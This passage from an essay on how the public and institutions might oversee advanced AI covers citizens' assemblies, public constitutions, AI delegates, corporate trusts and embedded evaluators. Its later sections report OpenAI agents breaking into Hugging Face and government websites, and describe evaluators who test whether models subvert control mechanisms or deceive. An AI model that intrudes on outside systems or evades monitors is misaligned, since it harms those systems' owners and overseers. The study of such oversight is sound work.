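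Landemore's own argument relies more on diversity than on numbers. *Democratic Reason* (2012) draws on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page showing that a varied group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the individually best ones. The best tend to think alike and get stuck in the same place, while a mixed group usually includes someone who can see a way forward. The mathematician Abigail Thompson later disputed that the theorem supports broad conclusions about society. The theorem also assumes that members recognise a better answer when shown one, an ability that an assembly judging a superintelligence's plan would lose early. Diversity would help the assembly notice that a plan ignores fishermen or wheelchair users, but not that two passages tens of thousands of pages apart contradict each other.

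Independence is also fragile, because every member reads the same briefing. Suppose half of all briefings are sound and give each member a 65% chance of being right, while the other half mislead and give each a 45% chance. The average member is still right 55% of the time, as before, but a majority of 101 is now right about 58% of the time instead of 84%, because a misleading briefing pushes everyone the same way. Adding members lowers this further, to almost exactly 50% with 1,001 members, because the majority is then nearly always right after a sound briefing and nearly always wrong after a misleading one.

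An assembly would do better to spend its money on a second briefing that challenges the first than on another 900 members. It could also let members call their own witnesses. Neither would help much if every witness had formed their opinion by asking the same AI system.

### What an assembly should decide

These limits suggest giving an assembly some decisions and keeping others away from it. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, separates four tasks:

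- Stating values, including how much risk a society will bear and for what. Xiyue thinks assemblies are exceptionally well suited to this, and cites France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, which turned a long-term emissions target into concrete proposals while debating who should carry the burden.
- Diagnosing a technical incident. Xiyue would leave this to experts, because it needs speed and specialised knowledge, and because the details might be dangerous to share.
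- Responding to an emergency. Officials have to act, but an assembly can decide beforehand what they may and may not do.
- Reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Xiyue gives this to assemblies as well.

DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* divides the work similarly, with experts explaining what is possible and the public deciding what is desirable. In the terms used here, an assembly would set goals and leave most case review to others.

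I find this persuasive up to a point, but Korinek and Balwit's doubt about separating ends from means applies here too. Suppose an assembly rules that companies must stop training any model that could help an amateur make a pathogen. Somebody then has to design a test for that ability and decide what score counts as a pass. If the test is too lenient, companies could keep training such models without anyone overruling the assembly. The assembly would need to approve the test as well as the rule, and to hear from experts who think the test is too easy.

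The most common objection is that assemblies are too slow. Landemore concedes that a full round might take years that nobody has, so her plan starts with a quick consultation. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* treats the delay as partly a benefit, since deliberation might slow decisions just enough to make them legitimate and safe. This reasoning works for a decision to launch something, where waiting usually does little harm, but not for decisions during an attack. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes parallel juries for safety, economic change, rights and the global commons, with a further jury to settle conflicts between them. Together they could handle more questions at once, although no single jury would learn any faster.

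An assembly can also meet too early. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* imagines a world climate assembly in the early 1970s that ranked air pollution first and treated climate change as a long-term problem. Governments could have cited that verdict for decades. The same commentary expects that AI safety would hardly come up in most countries' assemblies unless organisers raised it. If they do raise it, they set the agenda, and critics will say they steered members towards the answer. Letting members add their own questions and convening a new assembly every year or two would ease both problems.

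Secrecy is a harder problem, because the evidence that a model is dangerous may itself be dangerous. A convincing demonstration that a model can break into power stations also shows others how to do it. Courts sometimes handle sensitive evidence by clearing a few people to see it. An assembly could choose such a group from its own members by lot, but the other members would then have to rely on that group's account when they voted.

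The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers should study enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour, instead of sortition and deliberation. An assembly meets for a limited period, but an AI system will keep producing new cases to oversee after the members have left. Two regional parliaments in Belgium have set up permanent bodies chosen by lot since 2019, so a standing assembly with rotating members is at least possible.

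### Whether anyone has to listen

Ireland's assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion led to constitutional change because the national legislature had commissioned them and voters then approved the changes in referendums. There is no comparable legislature or referendum for the whole world. Landemore expects a global charter for AI to bind in the way the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. She acknowledges that many states that signed the Declaration violate it daily. She would also put some pressure on countries that refused to take part, which could lose access to joint safety research and to favourable arrangements for chips and computing power.

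Public opinion alone has not been enough to slow AI development so far. Hendrix reports five American polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration rejected a slowdown anyway.

How much this weakness matters depends on whether the rivals are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, each rival wants to cooperate as long as the others do, so a body with no power to punish can still succeed by assuring them that the others will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each rival does better by defecting whatever the others do, so the winner would ignore the body's ruling. The Universal Declaration is a discouraging model in either case, because its influence took decades to build, and a charter for superintelligence might have only a few years to take effect.

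### AI inside the assembly

AI seems able to solve some of the assembly's practical problems. Live machine translation would have helped the Global Assembly, and its evaluators recommended looking into digital tools for this. But AI translates worst in languages with little training text, so the members already disadvantaged by the use of English might get the worst translations. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026) expresses the hope that AI can also lift the limit of tens or hundreds of participants by summarising contributions from far more people.

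Taiwan has used AI in a real assembly. In 2024, as Tang recounts, the government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers asking what to do about fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used faked videos of real people. It chose 447 people to match the population, and they deliberated in groups of about ten. AI only facilitated the discussions, and members had to convince the rest of their table before an idea could go further. A Taiwanese language model then combined the proposals from 44 rooms into one package. According to Tang, 85% of members agreed with it and the rest said they could live with it. Legislators from several parties backed the measures, and advertisements impersonating people fell by 94% within a year. The fall was probably due more to the measures than to the way Taiwan chose the assembly's members, but the assembly helped get the measures passed.

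The best-known experiment is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher of public debate. It works like this:

1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible statements for the whole group.
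3. A second model predicts, from what each person wrote, how that person would rank the drafts. A voting rule combines the predictions and picks the most promising ones.
4. The members rank those drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system produces new drafts that take account of the criticisms, and the members vote again.

More than 5,000 people in Britain took part across the experiments. Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and rated the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less biased. The human mediators were laypeople, so a professional facilitator might have done better. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. The successful statements included dissenting views as well as the majority's. Results were similar in an online citizens' assembly of about 200 people,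 chosen to match the British population.

These results are good, but they measure only agreement. The machine did not check facts, so a group that shared a mistake could end up with a well-written statement of that mistake. Participants also never spoke to one another, so no one had to answer a stranger's objection, which is part of deliberation.

The drafting matters more as the stakes rise. Members vote only on statements the system writes, after it predicts which ones they will like. If several drafts would win a majority, the system decides the outcome by choosing which to show, and the members would not notice. Bakker has since proposed using AI models to draft a global constitution for AI that most people could accept, and Landemore's quick consultation builds on the idea.

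Landemore acknowledges the dangers, citing an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some were more secular or more individualist than those of any society on Earth. She suggests having several models debate, so that people can examine a record of their disagreements afterwards. But the handful of companies whose pace the assembly is supposed to judge would still control all of the models.

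## Public surveys and AI delegates in place of a seated body

An assembly seats a few hundred people to speak for everyone else. As a cheaper alternative, AI companies have asked a sample of people how a model should behave, then adjusted the model or its rules to fit the answers. Some researchers would go further and have AI systems predict what each person would say. These methods need no seated body, but someone still has to choose the questions, interpret the answers and decide whether to act on them.

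### The public constitution of 2023

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution, a written set of principles that a model uses to compare answers during training. Anthropic's staff compiled the version in use in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to get a constitution from the public instead. Anthropic ran the project with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which had been testing ways for ordinary people to shape AI.

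A survey firm recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. The researchers screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, such platforms are appealing because they can include very large numbers of people, whereas groups with more time and better coordination can dominate a traditional consultation.

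Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse, which left 275 statements. They also removed requests that a constitution could not carry out, such as one for the AI to report illegal activity.

Polis sorts voters into opinion groups according to how they vote, and in this case it found two. The researchers then scored each statement *s* by multiplying together the estimated chance that a random member of each group *g* would agree with it:

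GAC(*s*) = ∏ P(agree | *g*, *s*), taken over all groups *g*

Group-aware consensus (GAC) scores a statement by multiplying together its levels of support in each group. Suppose group A has 700 voters and group B has 300. One rule has the support of 98% of A but only 60% of B, or about 87% of all voters, and scores 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.59. Another has the support of 86% of each group and scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own constitution contained, which put the cut-off at 0.723. Only the second rule would get in, although slightly more people support the first.

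This protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough questions to form a group. If a rule harms 2% of people, spread evenly across both groups, and everyone else likes it, it scores 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.96, which equals the highest score in the experiment. The three valleys that lose power in the grid plan would be in this position.

Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's and the other using the company's. About half of the ideas in the public's version also appeared in the company's. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility, including for disabled people, and it described behaviour to encourage more often than behaviour to avoid.

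The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and did about as well as the other model in language and mathematics. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But its answers to political opinion surveys matched Americans' views less well, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues say this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. People can want an impartial assistant without being impartial themselves, so a model can follow the public's principles and still be a poor stand-in for the public.

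The researchers had no direct measure of whether a model follows its constitution, so they could not confirm that the model behaved as participants had asked. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) records that participants were invited to help pick rules for a chatbot. Someone who asks for a friendly, balanced chatbot has said very little about how a superintelligence should weigh the loss of three valleys against cheaper power for a continent.

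Anthropic was also free to ignore the result. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added a principle on disability rights from the experiment but did not adopt the public's constitution as a whole.

### OpenAI's ranking study

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* calls it a list of the model's values and asks why so few people have taken an interest in it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of public opinion on those values.

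About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. OpenAI showed each person between five and 20 requests to a chatbot, chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. Participants ranked four replies to each request and explained their choices, in their own language if they liked. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec.

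OpenAI compared these rankings with those of a reasoning model that applied the Model Spec to the same replies. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They disagreed with it most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI had already trained the model on data about human preferences. The company acknowledges that some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the text of the Model Spec.

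OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into amendments. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. The researcher noticed that participants would want the chatbot to pick up on an indirect sign of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this preference, but the manual method would not work for a million participants because a researcher cannot read that many comments.

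The proposals then went to internal review. One successful amendment clarified that the model may write persuasive political material for "an unspecified or broad audience", whichever politician or party it concerns. OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reproduces the old and new wording. OpenAI declined two other changes that had considerable support, as LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports. Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, which OpenAI rejected because of the danger of targeting individuals on a large scale. Many also wanted the model to write erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had better safeguards.

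OpenAI had a good reason to refuse tailored political content. A participant who ranks one persuasive letter sees that it is useful, but not the danger of producing millions like it. An assembly could have heard evidence about that danger and might well have reached the same decision. Instead, the company that sells the product decided which public wishes were too risky to grant, and it never took the final wording back to the participants. OpenAI also expects public input to have less effect on the highest-ranking rules in the Model Spec, which an oversight body would most want to set.

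Both exercises were therefore consultations, in which people could say what they wanted but could not overrule the company. Consultations can still put some pressure on a company. Anthropic and OpenAI published their data, so anyone can compare what people asked for with what they got. A company that openly ignored 90% of the public on an important question would face demands for an explanation, though it could avoid them by not asking the public in the first place.

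### Who writes the rules now

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, was its main author, and her colleague Joe Carlsmith wrote large parts of it. Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments, but did not put the text to a public vote.

The constitution gives safety priority over Claude's other ethical commitments. Safety here mainly means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period, when a model may have flawed values without anyone, including the model, knowing it. Claude may object to instructions and refuse to help with things it thinks are wrong, but it should not resist correction by lying, sabotaging work or copying itself elsewhere. If its overseers disagree about safety, Anthropic makes the final decision through its official processes.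 Anthropic argues that it has this role because current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude's training and oversight, not because it has any special wisdom.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Its models should serve what people value, subject to human oversight and within firm boundaries set by OpenAI. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment and other public feedback as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. The public can comment, but OpenAI wrote the Model Spec, decides when to change it, and can decline the public's suggestions.

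A model that followed either document perfectly would accept correction from people, which matters a great deal if its values turn out to be wrong. But those people would be the company's staff or others it had authorised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, complains that most AI companies talk about "doing something democratic" without a plan for it.

### Simulating a group that deliberates

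A survey covers only the questions in it, while a widely used model meets new ones every minute. Jan Leike (2023), in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, suggested a way to extend people's judgments to questions they had never discussed. Leike led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, but he presented the idea as his own and not as company policy. It works roughly like this:

1. Small groups of people deliberate on questions of value, with AI helping them understand the facts.
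2. Developers train a language model on records of those deliberations.
3. When a new question comes up, the model simulates how such groups would deliberate on it, and developers use the conclusions to guide AI systems.

Leike had in mind questions like how a chatbot should reply to someone who asks about abortion and, later, which drugs are safe enough to approve. He described the proposal as a step towards Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.

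Unlike Yudkowsky's proposal, this one allows a fairly simple test. Developers could have real groups deliberate on 200 questions, train the model on 150 of them and see whether it predicts the groups' conclusions on the other 50. They could repeat the test every year with new people and questions.

Part of the technology already existed. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues had built a system that predicted group members' approval of its draft statements, as the later Habermas Machine did. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's new language model makes compromises*, the system wrote 16 statements and chose the one with the highest predicted average approval. Suppose five people would rate one statement 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1, and would all rate another 5. The first has the higher average, 5.8 against 5, but a rule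 that protected the least satisfied person would choose the second. A simulated group needs such a rule too, and whoever sets it influences every later decision.

The test also works best for questions that people could answer themselves. To form a view on a 40,000-page grid plan, the real groups would need AI summaries and advice. If the simulation then matched their conclusions, that might only show that the same AI had shaped both.

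Simulation also leaves people out of the deliberation. In a real assembly, a member may discover that a neighbour's objection is better than she had thought, and can later explain the decision to people who dislike it. A simulated assembly might reach the same conclusion without anyone learning anything. This could make the public a less competent overseer, much as developers who relied on AI help understood the code they were writing less well.

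### A delegate for every person

An AI delegate is an AI system that votes or argues on behalf of one person, according to its model of what that person wants. In October 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander imagined a legislature made up entirely of delegates, the "Parliament of Angels", as one of five visions in an essay on why people might hand important decisions to AI. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, each person would have an AI representative that votes as they would after thousands of hours studying the issue.

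One advantage of AI delegates is that nobody has to choose representatives, because everyone has one. Another is that a delegate can read all 40,000 pages and check page 3,100 against page 31,000. People in the three valleys would have delegates with information about the power cuts, although those delegates would hold only one vote in 10,000. They would have to persuade the other delegates, as small minorities have to persuade other voters now.

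Whether such a parliament counts as human oversight depends on how faithfully the delegates represent people, and on whether anyone can check. Alexander's description also combines two roles. Political theorists distinguish a delegate, who votes as constituents wish, from a trustee, who votes for what seems best for them. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) applies this distinction to AI. An AI that votes as you would now is a delegate in that sense, but one that votes as you would after a year of study has to use some of its own judgment about what you would conclude.

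### How well models predict individuals

The best-known test of simulated individuals is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer a long social survey as that person would. The participants took the same survey themselves, and again two weeks later.

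The simulations matched people's answers about 69% of the time, while the participants matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. The simulations therefore did about 85% as well as the participants did (0.69 ÷ 0.81), compared with about 71% for simulations built only from a person's demographic details. The interviews also narrowed the gap in accuracy between political groups, from about 12 percentage points to about 8.

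A larger test gave less encouraging results. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built simulations of people from their detailed answers to earlier surveys, then compared each simulation's answers with the person's own in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The correlation averaged about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than chance. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people. The simulations' answers also varied less than the real ones, and the simulations were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes, or political views far from the centre.

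The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Park and colleagues mostly asked about attitudes that come up in a long interview about someone's life, while many of the later studies put people in unfamiliar situations. An oversight body would often face unfamiliar decisions too. Both studies used models much weaker than those of late 2026. Newer models would probably do better, but the gaps between groups may not have closed.

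Whether delegates' errors lean one way matters more to a vote than how often they err, so a parliament whose delegates are 95% accurate could make worse decisions than one whose delegates are 85% accurate. Suppose 52% of people would support a plan and 48% would oppose it. If delegates get 15% of voters wrong on each side, the plan receives 0.85 × 52 + 0.15 × 48, or 51.4% of the vote, and still passes. With billions of voters, such random errors nearly cancel out. But if delegates misread only 5% of the supporters and none of the opponents, the plan receives 49.4% and fails.

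The delegates' errors would probably lean in the same direction, because a few companies would supply the models behind most of them. *From Delegates to Trustees* tested this by simulating votes on American policy questions. When told to give more weight to people's long-term interests, the models voted closer to expert opinion on questions where experts broadly agree, but closer to their own default positions on the other questions. The instruction to vote as someone would after long study might have a similar effect, leaving eight billion delegates sharing some of their makers' opinions.

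### Checking a delegate

A person could check an ordinary delegate by looking at some of its votes. If it misrepresents her 5% of the time and she reviews 20 votes at random, she still has a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong. People would do better to pool their checks. If a million people each reviewed 20 votes, even a slight lean against farmers or religious minorities would show up clearly. They would have to record what they wanted before seeing how the delegate had voted, so that its explanation could not sway them.

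This does not work for a delegate that votes as you would after study, because you haven't done the studying. Suppose yours votes to close your town's hospital. You object, and it replies that you would agree if you had spent 3,000 hours on health policy. It may be right, since a delegate better informed than you will sometimes surprise you. But a delegate that had misunderstood you, or that followed its maker's opinions, could give the same reply, and you couldn't tell which had happened just from the fact that you disagree.

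Researchers could test the prediction by recording each delegate's forecast, paying the person to study the question independently, and comparing the forecast with the person's eventual opinion. At 2,000 hours, each comparison would take a working year. A hundred hours would be more practical, and citizens' assemblies already collect some of the necessary data when they ask members for their opinions before and after they deliberate. A delegate that failed at 100 hours should not be trusted at 2,000, though one that passed might still fail at 2,000. The study materials would have to come from a source other than the AI being tested.

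Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* defends AI delegates, but objects that simulated people can stand in for everyone while giving the real people no way to correct them. It proposes that each person's agent learn their views, deliberate with other agents, and return to the person for revision. This lets people correct the agent's errors about their present views. If the agent returns with a new argument, however, the person has to judge whether it is good or only persuasive, and may have to do so on hundreds of subjects.

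A delegate could learn a person's reasons as well as their votes. Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes students who trained AI agents to make political decisions for them. One student answered only five questions, but explained at length what principles to apply, what evidence to use and where to make exceptions. His answer on emissions also covered pollution and deforestation, but he told the agent not to extend it to ESG, the environmental, social and governance standards that some investors use. An auditor could check a surprising vote against written reasons like these, but couldn't tell from them whether the student would have kept the same principles after a year of study.

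People could also keep the final vote for themselves. In *Constituency-sized AI congress*, a short proposal on an internet forum, personal agents debate until they find the best available compromises, and the constituency then votes on them. That restores people's power to refuse, but like the grid panel, they would have to judge a plan they had no time to read.

The strongest reply compares AI delegates with human politicians. Nobody checks whether a legislator votes as each constituent would, and a member of the 2021 Global Assembly represented about 79 million people without having met most of them. A delegate that had interviewed you for two hours would know far more about you than your member of parliament. The comparison supports letting delegates advise, but it is weaker for binding votes. Legislators make different mistakes from one another, their opponents look for those mistakes,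 and voters can replace them. An update to one company's model could change the votes of a billion delegates overnight.

The European Parliament took a position on binding votes on 12 November 2026, when it adopted a resolution by 405 votes to 133. According to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026), the resolution holds that AI should not replace human political responsibility or lead to purely automated political decisions. The politicians who voted for it had an interest in the outcome, since the Parliament of Angels would replace them. But binding delegates would at least need people with the authority to audit the models, suspend those that failed and order a new vote. These overseers could not all be delegates themselves, so someone would have to choose people for the job.

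## Trustees, boards and outside assessors at AI companies

A few people already hold oversight jobs like this at the leading AI companies. Anthropic has trustees who elect most of its directors, OpenAI has a safety committee that can hold back a model's release, and since autumn 2026 both companies have arranged for outside researchers to work in their offices. These people can learn far more about the newest models than an assembly could, but the public chose none of them.

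### Anthropic's trustees

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors and can remove them, which gives directors a strong reason to put profit first. Anthropic expected this to serve the public badly if AI did great harm to people who had never done business with the company. It therefore created a body of five trustees who hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* calls this arrangement an experiment. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) gives the original timetable, under which the trustees would choose one of the five directors, then two, and eventually three, a majority.

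Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year-long search. When Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined the Trust, Anthropic listed three other trustees, of whom only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, had served from the start. Trustees own no Anthropic stock, take no share of its profits and are paid only for their time, which removes the most obvious motive for approving a dangerous but profitable release. But they serve one-year terms, depend on one another for reappointment, and choose new trustees in consultation with the company.

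The trustees choose directors, who oversee the chief executive, who runs the company that trains Claude. The trustees also advise the board on critical decisions and receive advance notice of certain major corporate actions, but they don't approve models. A trustee who thought a model too dangerous to release could try to persuade the directors or help replace them, but either might take too long to stop a release that was only days away.

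A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement, though Anthropic expected most changes to have that agreement. The company included this provision because people rarely design such a body correctly the first time, and it said the required majority would rise as the Trust's power grew. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked.

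Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, on 26 October 2026, gave some details of how control of the company is divided. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026), the Trust's power to elect a majority of the board has no end date, although it can still be amended. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They can give away most of their wealth without losing that vote, but their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

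If the founders' share also counts in a vote to change the Trust, nobody could assemble a supermajority without them. The founders would need other stockholders to join them, but might need only a few. With a threshold of 75%, chosen only for illustration, they would need another 24.9 percentage points, about half of the votes that other stockholders hold. The trustees' independence from the founders would then depend on a few large investors.

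The trustees' power to dismiss a majority of the board is considerable on paper, but they look weaker on information and competence. Most of what they know about a model presumably comes from the company, and Anthropic mentions no technical staff working for the Trust. The original five trustees included Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. The four Anthropic listed when it announced Bernanke's appointment have backgrounds in global health, national security, law, policy and economics. They could probably recognize reckless behavior by executives, but they would need someone else to judge whether a safety test was any good.

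### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and that non-profit's successor, the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the directors of the business. The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees safety. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) made the committee independent of management, with the machine-learning professor Zico Kolter as chair. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards for a new model, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the committee oversees those decisions. Terms that OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025 also let the committee halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would permit.

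OpenAI's safety committee reviews individual cases, which Anthropic's trustees don't do, and its chair can follow the technical argument. It is less certain that a refusal by the committee would stand. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman was back within a week, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without the staff. Anthropic's trustees might face the same problem if its researchers sided with the executives.

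The committee also depends on bad news reaching it. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had warned management about poor monitoring of new models during tests. Managers replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

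### METR inside Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage while only the company's staff are using it, and some risks come from gaps in a company's procedures, such as monitors that don't cover every running copy of a model.

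Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access. The company explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the team's six members equipment and desks.

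*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto what the six independent evaluators publish. Earlier terms were much stricter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's August report on the risks of its models, and Anthropic could have blocked publication of the review, though it made no redactions.

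The closer access soon revealed information that outsiders could not have found. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below 2, and Anthropic acknowledged in it that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

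METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a wider estimate, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. The public has to take much of this on trust, because although METR could state its main conclusions freely, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers are in roughly the same position as the grid panel with its hundred-page summary, except that people outside the company wrote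 this one.

METR also had little time. Bot Mutiny estimates that the work took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. At 40 hours a week, that is 1,100 hours, less than one person would need to read the 40,000-page grid plan once. METR took no payment, but it did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data, so some of its checking relied on the product of the company it was assessing. That probably mattered little for counting benchmark scores, but it would matter a great deal if the question were whether those models could be trusted.

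A month before Anthropic announced the access, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not one. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of the companies' employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR had earlier said, in a note on its role, that it did not claim to audit anyone or to provide meaningful oversight.

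Friendship with the people under review is a weakness, but few people understand frontier models and have never worked beside a developer, and METR did contradict its host on a sensitive point. The objection that METR lacks power is harder to answer. METR works at Anthropic by invitation and can publish a warning, but it can't stop a training run or a release. Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors work for a public agency that can issue orders.

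### Four narrower pilots at OpenAI

Altman had promised the same employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to align or control them, and whether a model's reasoning would give it away.
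- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. It also expects to test the monitors that should catch such behaviour.
- Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire will examine the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems.

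Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. They can read the raw written reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce is allowed to say which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions.

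It may not publish any results about internal-only models. Apollo had those models in mind when it argued for embedded evaluators, so a reader of the public report could learn that released models look safe without learning about the model that worried the assessors most. The Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to halt a release, will receive the complete findings. This gives it some evidence that OpenAI's managers did not write, and may be the most useful part of the pilot.

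Apollo also faces restrictions when it talks to OpenAI employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's rule that it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and is not on an approved list. These restrictions might well discourage an engineer from raising a complaint about managers.

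Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

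Outsiders can find things a company has missed. Görgen notes that OpenAI's agents entered websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026, and that Transluce, which had no embedded access, discovered the intrusions before OpenAI did.

### The White House accord

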